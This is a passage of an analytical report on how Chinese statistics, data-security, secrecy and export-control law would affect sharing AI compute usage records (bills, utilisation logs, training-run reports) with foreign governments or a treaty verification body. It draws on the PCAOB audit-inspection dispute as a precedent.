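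A cloud operator counts as a data-service company if it earns at least 20 million yuan a year from its main business and spends at least 10 per cent of that revenue on developing data technology and products. At the speed assumed in the running example, 20,000 accelerators would add 8 million teraflops to its return. The form does not specify numerical precision, although the same chip can be several times faster at low precision than at high. The form excludes storage that a cloud company provides to customers but has no matching exclusion for computing power, so the operator should probably include the accelerators it rents out.

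The survey measures capacity rather than use, so an idle campus and a busy one could have the same figure. It covers how many large models data-service companies have, but not their customers, bills, machine logs or individual training runs. It therefore contains nothing equivalent to records (a) to (d), and only part of what an operator's totals would show.

Even these figures are not freely available. The survey rules quote Article 28 of the Statistics Law, which forbids anyone to disclose survey data that could identify a respondent, or to use it for non-statistical purposes. If one company owned nearly all the capacity in a province, the data would still identify it after its name was removed. Checking compliance with an AI treaty is also hard to describe as a statistical purpose.

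The government can still publish national totals, which it plans to do in an annual survey report. To give figures for each operator to a treaty body, it would need to collect them under a different law. The ban concerns data obtained through the survey, so it should not stop an operator from disclosing the same capacity figure from its own books, if no other law prevents this.

### How the five records fare

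| Record | State secrets | Export controls | Counter-espionage risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Customer identity file | Only if the customer's identity or its link to a project is secret | None | Low for one company; high for a list of defence customers |
| (b) Bill | Only if it reveals secret work | None | Low for an ordinary customer |
| (c) Utilisation logs | Likely if the cluster does secret work | Possible if they reveal controlled technology | Moderate; higher for sensitive systems |
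| (d) Training-run report | Likely for a secret project | None for a bare report; likely for a technical report under the draft catalogue | Moderate for a leading model |
| (e) Totals | Possible if the combined data reveals secret matters | None | High if somebody secretly collects them from several operators |

The Statistics Law does not affect any of these records while they remain in the operator's own files.

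### Licences and the CAC's assessment

A licence to export technology answers a different question from the CAC's assessment. The CAC examines the risks of sending particular data to a particular recipient, whereas the commerce authorities consider whether the recipient should have the technology at all. JETRO sets out the main features of the two kinds of licence:

| | CAC assessment | Catalogue licence | Dual-use licence |
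|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | CAC | Provincial commerce and science departments | Ministry of Commerce |
| Main concerns | Necessity, data security, the recipient's laws | Trade and technology policy, national security | National security, end user and end use |
| Usual time limit | 57 working days in all | 30 working days before the contract, 15 after it | 45 working days |
| Duration | Three years | One contract | Up to one year for a single licence, three for a general one |

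If a company applied for a catalogue licence and then for a CAC assessment, the two could take 102 working days, or about 143 calendar days, almost as long as the training run in the example. The company could save time by applying for both together, since the CAC accepts a draft contract. But it should not sign the contract until the commerce department has given preliminary approval.

A dual-use licence replaces a catalogue licence for the same technology, but neither clearly replaces the CAC's assessment. Shanghai's 2024 negative list refers companies with export-controlled data to the Export Control Law, the Foreign Trade Law and the CAC's 2024 provisions. Beijing's 2024 list excludes data that needs a licence under the Export Control Law, but this exclusion does not waive the national rules. If a technical run report contains restricted technology and is also designated important data,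 the company should assume that it needs both a licence and the CAC's assessment.

For restricted technology that is also a state secret, JETRO lists a secrecy permit among the documents that a company must submit with its licence application. The company therefore needs both, and must get the permit first. CAC approval of a transfer doesn't make a secret record exportable either. Secrets at the lowest level normally expire after ten years at most, so the missile institute's bill might eventually lose its protection. The operator would then have to grade the bill under the ordinary data rules before sending it abroad.

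## Requests from foreign governments and international bodies

Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to provide data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval. The ban applies to every grade of data, so giving a customer's bill to a foreign government can be illegal even if the bill is general data, contains no secret and needs no export licence. An operator therefore has to know who will receive a record as well as how sensitive it is.

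### Article 36 and its parallels

DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) translates the article as two sentences. The first requires the Chinese authorities to handle foreign bodies' requests for data under the relevant laws and treaties, or on the principle of equality and reciprocity. The second contains the ban. Article 3 of the law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise. This definition probably includes even a one-line email, and it covers all five kinds of compute usage record.

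Article 36 depends on where the data is stored, whereas the CAC's assessment covers data that a company collects or produces in mainland China and then sends abroad. If a Chinese operator's engineers keep a Malaysian data centre's logs on Chinese servers, Article 36 applies to that copy even if the assessment doesn't. The article also doesn't require the data to leave the country, so an operator that hands a printout to a foreign official on its own campus is still providing data stored in China.

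Where Article 36's ban on providing data without approval and the security assessment requirement both apply, companies have to satisfy both. The industry bodies' compliance guide lists the ban separately from the assessment and from export licences, and does not limit it to important data. Feng and colleagues also treat Article 36 approval as a separate requirement.

Three other rules resemble Article 36:

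| Rule | What it covers | Foreign recipient | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Any data stored in mainland China | Judicial or law enforcement bodies | The "competent authorities", not named |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | Personal information stored there | The same | The same |
| MIIT's trial measures, Article 21 | Industrial, telecom and radio data stored there | Industrial, telecom and radio enforcement bodies | MIIT |
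| International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law, Article 4 | Evidence and other help in criminal cases | Foreign countries | The competent authorities |

Article 41 matters mainly for the customer identity file, which names contact persons and owners. The exemptions for small exports of personal information do not remove the need for Article 41 approval, so even a single owner's passport scan would require it.

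Only MIIT's trial measures, among the four, name the approving ministry. They could apply to all five records, which are telecom data when a licensed data centre holds them.

The criminal-assistance law would apply if, for example, foreign prosecutors wanted an operator's records to prove that someone had smuggled accelerators. In *中国颁布刑事司法协助新规，助力跨境刑事涉案资产追索*, Han Kun lawyer Liao (2024) explains that seven Chinese bodies, including the Supreme People's Court and the ministries of justice, public security and state security, issued the first detailed rules under that law in April 2024. A request for a single billing record could therefore pass through several offices.

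### Penalties and indirect transfers

Under Article 48 of the Data Security Law, an organisation that breaks the ban can be fined between 100,000 and 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine is between 1 million and 5 million yuan, and the authorities may suspend the business or revoke its licences. Each responsible manager can be fined up to 500,000 yuan. Sending personal information without approval could also lead to much larger fines under the Personal Information Protection Law.

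MIIT's draft guidance on penalties, *工业和信息化领域数据安全行政处罚裁量指引（试行）（征求意见稿）*, suggests when officials might consider the consequences of a violation serious. One criterion is the leak or illegal acquisition of more than 100 million items of general data. If each of the 20,000 accelerators in the running example logged one reading a second, and each reading counted as an item, the logs would pass that figure in about 83 minutes. A training-run report, by contrast, might count as a single item. Another criterion is that the violation involves important data from at least two data handlers, which any scheme that pools several operators' records would easily meet.

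The draft also provides for a lighter penalty if a company acted under coercion. An operator that handed over records because a foreign government threatened to cut off its chip supply might claim coercion, although officials could answer that it should have applied for approval first.

Sending the records through another company does not necessarily avoid the ban. Zhou, Li and Chen (2021), in *How would the Data Security Law Impact Cross-Border Compliance Investigations and Litigations?*, consider a Chinese subsidiary whose foreign parent passes the subsidiary's data to an authority. They think the subsidiary's liability may depend on whether it controlled the data, knew about the disclosure or consented to it. They advise the subsidiary to seek approval if it expects an authority to become involved, even when the data is already abroad.

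Under the American proposal of 2024, Chinese resellers of American computing power would have reported to the Department of Commerce through their American provider. A reseller that took the figures from its servers in China would have known that they were going to a foreign government. However, according to Zhou, Li and Chen, Article 36 generally does not cover data that a company collects and stores directly abroad, even if the data originates in China. Sending important or personal data to the foreign server may still need an assessment.

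### How broadly to read "law enforcement"

The law does not define "foreign judicial or law enforcement body". Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) suggests that the restriction may affect requests from private parties collecting evidence for civil disputes as well as requests from governments. Zhou, Li and Chen think the phrase, read literally, could include any part of the American executive branch, such as the Department of Justice or the Securities and Exchange Commission.

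The Chinese wording supports a fairly broad reading, because *zhifa* ("law enforcement") covers the work of ordinary regulators as well as the police and prosecutors that the English term tends to suggest. The compliance guide uses it for industry regulators' supervision of companies, and MIIT's draft on penalties uses it for officials who investigate data-security violations. MIIT's trial measures apply almost the same phrase to foreign telecom and radio regulators. This usage is the best official evidence of what the phrase means, though a ministry's measures cannot settle the meaning of a law.

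The drafting history supports the same conclusion. Zhou, Li and Chen report that the first draft covered only law enforcement bodies, and that the second added judicial ones. Both drafts dealt with data that a foreign body had requested. The ban in the final law does not have this condition, so it also covers a company that volunteers its records. The maximum fine for an organisation rose from 1 million yuan in the second draft to 5 million in the law.

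A broad reading would also suit the article's purpose. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) classes it as a blocking statute, a law that stops companies from complying with certain foreign demands. Lin (2025), a legal scholar at Sichuan University, argues in *外国数据法效力的域外扩张与中国范式研究* that American and European data laws increasingly reach into other countries, and urges China to strengthen its means of blocking their improper use. If the aim is to stop foreign governments from using companies to bypass the Chinese authorities, it matters little whether a prosecutor or a commerce ministry makes the demand.

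A narrower reading also has good arguments behind it. The words "judicial or law enforcement" would be unnecessary if the legislature had wanted to cover all foreign government bodies. The article's references to requests, treaties and reciprocity are typical of rules on legal assistance between states. The article also follows Article 35, which concerns data that the Chinese police and security services need to protect national security or investigate crimes. This context suggests that the article covers investigations and legal proceedings rather than every contact with a foreign government body.

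The broadest reading would also be hard to apply. Zhou, Li and Chen conclude that even routine financial filings with the SEC need approval. By the same logic, a Chinese exporter would need approval to give a foreign customs office an invoice stored in Shanghai, because customs officers enforce the law. Chinese companies send foreign authorities a huge number of these documents, and the Chinese government does not appear to review each one.

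The most sensible test is probably what the foreign body will do with the data. If it can use a record to investigate somebody, impose a penalty or decide whether a company has complied with the law, Article 36 should apply, whatever the body is called. If it only uses the record for research or to provide a service, the article should not apply. This reading gives the words "law enforcement" some effect without limiting them to the police. It is only an interpretation, and an operator that relied on it to send records without approval would take a considerable risk.

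Foreign courts offer little guidance on what "important data" means, and their orders may conflict with Chinese law. The US Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that American courts can order a company to produce evidence even if a foreign blocking statute forbids it. In *Cadence v. Syntronic* (2022), a federal court in California ordered a Chinese company to produce computers in the United States and rejected its argument that the Personal Information Protection Law prevented this. An operator with business in both countries could therefore be penalized in the United States for withholding a record and in China for handing it over.

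### Four possible recipients

A foreign commerce ministry that enforces chip rules is the clearest case of a foreign enforcement body. It would use a training-run report to find out how a Chinese company obtained its accelerators, and could respond by refusing licences or punishing suppliers. Only a reading limited to courts, police and prosecutors would exclude it. Which Chinese authority would have to approve the report is less clear. MIIT handles requests from foreign "industrial" enforcement bodies, which might seem to include the American export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, because of its name. But the bureau's work is closer to that of China's Ministry of Commerce, so the operator would be wise to ask both ministries.

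A government AI institute is harder to classify. Suppose it tests models, publishes research and has no power to inspect or fine companies. An operator that gives it anonymised power readings for a study of how to recognise training runs is hard to describe as providing data to law enforcement. That could change if the institute passes its findings to a regulator. The American institute, for example, belongs to the same department as BIS. A written promise not to share the data would help the operator's case, but much less so if the law of the institute's country allowed other agencies to demand the data anyway.

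The secretariat of a treaty body has a stronger argument than either. Article 36 refers to the institutions "of foreign countries", and an international organisation is not an institution of any one country, particularly if China is a member. Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish verification, meaning audits and reviews of compute logs, from enforcement, such as fining a data centre or seizing its chips. A secretariat that only verified compliance could say it did not enforce anything.

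However, verification under the same framework is meant to uncover violations so that somebody can act on them. If the secretariat gives its evidence to member states, their enforcement agencies can read it, and a Chinese official could reasonably treat the secretariat as a channel to those agencies. If China did not belong to the treaty, the official would have even less reason to distinguish between the two. An operator should therefore not assume that a treaty body falls outside the article unless the treaty or the Chinese government says so.

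The ban does not normally cover private auditors. A foreign accounting firm hired to check the operator's sales figures for investors is not a law enforcement body, so the ordinary data rules apply. The situation is different if a foreign ministry requires the audit and receives the report, because the auditor is then collecting the data on the ministry's behalf and the operator knows it. The same concern arises when a data centre in Singapore asks a Chinese customer for ownership documents to satisfy American chip rules. The data centre may only want them for its own files, but the customer should find out whether it plans to send them to BIS.

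### What a treaty could change

Article 36 expressly allows the Chinese authorities to rely on treaties and agreements that China has "concluded or acceded to", in China Daily's translation (*Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). But treaties are mentioned only in the article's first sentence, which covers how the authorities handle requests. The second sentence bans unapproved transfers and makes no exception for treaties. A treaty that obliged China to share training-run reports would therefore give the authorities a strong reason to approve the transfers, but it would not clearly allow an operator to send a report without approval.

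The treaty could deal with this by stating how China would give its approval. For example, it might name MIIT as the responsible authority, and MIIT could then issue a general approval for reports with an agreed content and recipient, so the operator would not have to apply again for each training run. Approval would still be required, but China would give most of it when it ratified the treaty and issued the domestic rules.

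A treaty that removed the approval requirement would need ratification by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, because China's law on concluding treaties requires the Committee to ratify agreements whose terms are inconsistent with Chinese laws. An understanding between two ministries could therefore organise approvals under Article 36, but it would be a doubtful basis for ignoring the requirement.

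Approval under Article 36 would not meet every requirement. If MIIT had designated the operator's logs as important data, the logs would still need the CAC's assessment unless the treaty's implementing rules provided otherwise. State secrets and controlled technology would also need their own provisions. Negotiators could avoid many of these complications by keeping the agreed report very short.

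Without a treaty, the Chinese authorities can decide on such requests on the basis of reciprocity. The US Department of Commerce would be more likely to receive reports on Chinese training runs if it offered equivalent reports on American ones. A one-sided demand backed by the threat of chip controls would fit the principle poorly.

The treaty clause in Shanghai's 2024 negative list goes further than Article 36 because it puts treaties above domestic law where the two differ. The clause also has some national support. Shanghai officials said that the national data security coordination mechanism approved the list, and that the city filed it with the CAC and the National Data Administration.

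Even so, the clause would be a weak basis for sending compute usage records abroad. A local list cannot override a national law. The clause also applies only if the treaty and Chinese law differ, and they would not differ if the treaty left approval to each country's own procedures. The city's later list omits the clause, and under the accompanying measures, other rules in laws, administrative regulations and the requirements of the CAC or sector regulators take precedence. Those rules would include Article 36 and MIIT's parallel rule.

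Less formal talks have had modest results so far. Geopolitechs reports that the CAC and the European Commission's trade department had met twice by early 2026 to discuss transfers of non-personal data. The most concrete outcome was a working group on cars, and China's automotive guidance of February 2026 left the assessment in place. Similar talks on AI might produce a useful definition of a training-run report without removing any approvals.

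### The dispute over audit papers

China has had a long dispute with the United States about foreign inspection of Chinese companies' records. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, including those in China. Its inspectors need the auditors' working papers, which show how they checked a company's accounts. The PCAOB is legally a non-profit corporation rather than a government agency, but China still treated its inspections as a matter for the state. Chinese controls might therefore apply to a compute inspector even if it were a private body.

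For well over a decade, the Chinese authorities refused to give the PCAOB full access, citing sovereignty and the risk that auditors' working papers contained state secrets. Rules from 2009 required auditors to keep these papers in China and called for Chinese regulators to carry out most of any on-site inspection. Article 177 of the revised Securities Law, in force since March 2020, added a ban much like Article 36. Foreign securities regulators may not investigate directly in China, and nobody may send documents about securities business abroad without official consent.

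The United States responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020, which would ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three consecutive years. Congress later reduced the period to two years. Many large Chinese companies might have lost their American listings.

In August 2022, the PCAOB signed an agreement with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) and China's Ministry of Finance. The PCAOB emphasised that it alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and that its inspectors would see complete working papers and could interview the auditors' staff directly. The CSRC emphasised that the American side would obtain the papers through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in the interviews. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a government can require documents to pass through it without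 choosing or editing them.

More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting four audits from each of two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. They could view certain sensitive details, such as personal information, but not keep copies. In December 2022, the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access. Its reports, published in May 2023, found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits, so the inspectors had evidently seen enough to assess the quality of the work.

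However, the most sensitive companies may have avoided the test. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. A compute agreement might have a similar result if China excluded military and government clusters before letting inspectors in. Foreign governments would then have good access to commercial data centres but very little to the ones that worried them most.

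To match the agreement, the CSRC and three other Chinese bodies issued new confidentiality rules in February 2023, which took effect on 31 March. The new rules no longer say that Chinese regulators should carry out most of an on-site inspection. But working papers must still be stored in mainland China. Companies and auditors also still need official consent before they cooperate with a foreign regulator's inspection or give the regulator documents, though the agreement made this consent much easier to obtain.

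The precedent shows that China can accept fairly intrusive inspections, even after years of refusing them on grounds of secrecy. But in that case the United States could threaten Chinese companies with a specific and very expensive penalty, and China wanted them to keep their access to American investors. Audit papers also mostly concern individual companies' finances, whereas training-run reports and data-centre logs relate directly to a technology in which the two countries compete. A compute agreement would probably need stronger incentives, such as access to accelerators or equally detailed information about American training runs.

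### Four ways of sharing the records

Suppose that a treaty limits large training runs and that its members want to check the run in the example. They could design the reporting in several ways:

| Design | Approval under Article 36 | CAC assessment | What the foreign side can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator reports directly abroad | Yes, if the recipient is an enforcement body or a channel to one | Yes, if an authority has designated the report as important data | Each reported run, though not whether the report is true |
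| The operator reports to a Chinese ministry, which passes on totals | Not for the report to the ministry; the government decides what to release | Not for the operator's report; unclear for the ministry's totals | Very little without trusting the ministry |
| The operator or ministry confirms whether a run crossed a threshold | Yes, if the operator answers an enforcement body directly | Probably not, unless an authority has designated the answer as important data | Compliance with one limit, if the answer is honest |
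| Foreign inspectors read the records in China | Yes, if the inspectors work for an enforcement body or a channel to one | Probably not, if no data leaves China | The records themselves |

Direct reporting is the simplest design for a foreign ministry but the most difficult for an operator, which would need approval under Article 36 even for a report classified as general data. A standing approval could cover a series of identical reports, but Article 36 sets no deadline for the authorities to decide. The operator might also need its customer's authorisation to report any figures the customer had supplied in confidence.

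Reporting to a Chinese ministry avoids the operator's problem under Article 36 because the recipient is Chinese. The ministry would need a legal basis for collecting the reports, and Article 38 of the Data Security Law requires it to keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. That duty and the secrecy rules could prevent it from releasing some totals. The main weakness is that foreign governments would have to trust the ministry's calculations, even though verification is needed because the governments don't trust each other.

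A yes-or-no answer discloses far less than a report, but it still carries legal risk. The operator's written "yes" is a record of information, and it could be the evidence that leads a foreign agency to act. The operator would therefore still need approval to send the answer directly to an enforcement body. If a Chinese ministry collected the answers and passed them on, it could take responsibility for the disclosure instead of the operator.

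The threshold also affects how much the answer reveals. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention two possible triggers, 10^25 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster's capacity. The run in the example exceeds the first threshold, but its cluster sustains only 8×10^18 operations a second, so the answer for the second would be "no" if it were based on sustained speed.

A verifier who asks repeatedly can build a detailed record from these simple answers. The cluster performs about 6.9×10^23 operations a day and reaches 10^25 in about 14.5 days. A verifier who asked every evening whether the run had crossed the threshold would get the first "yes" on day 15 and, knowing the start date, could calculate that the cluster's average speed was between 7.7×10^18 and 8.3×10^18 operations a second. One question a year would reveal much less. An approval should therefore limit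 the number and frequency of questions as well as their subject. It would also need updating if the treaty's threshold changed, which Al Ramiah and colleagues expect as AI developers learn to do more with less computation.

Inspection inside China gives foreign experts the best evidence, because they can compare the training-run report with the bill and the utilisation logs. It probably avoids the CAC's assessment. But if the inspectors work for a foreign enforcement body, Article 36 still applies, because the operator would be showing them data stored in China. The dual-use controls and the secrecy law could also apply.

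The inspectors would have to report their findings abroad. An agreement could let them view the logs in China, as PCAOB inspectors viewed the most sensitive details in Hong Kong, and take home only a signed finding that the run was above or below the limit. The Chinese authorities could approve the wording of that finding in advance, provided they could not change the result. But if the inspectors suspected cheating, they would want to take evidence home, and the treaty would need a separate procedure for approving its release.
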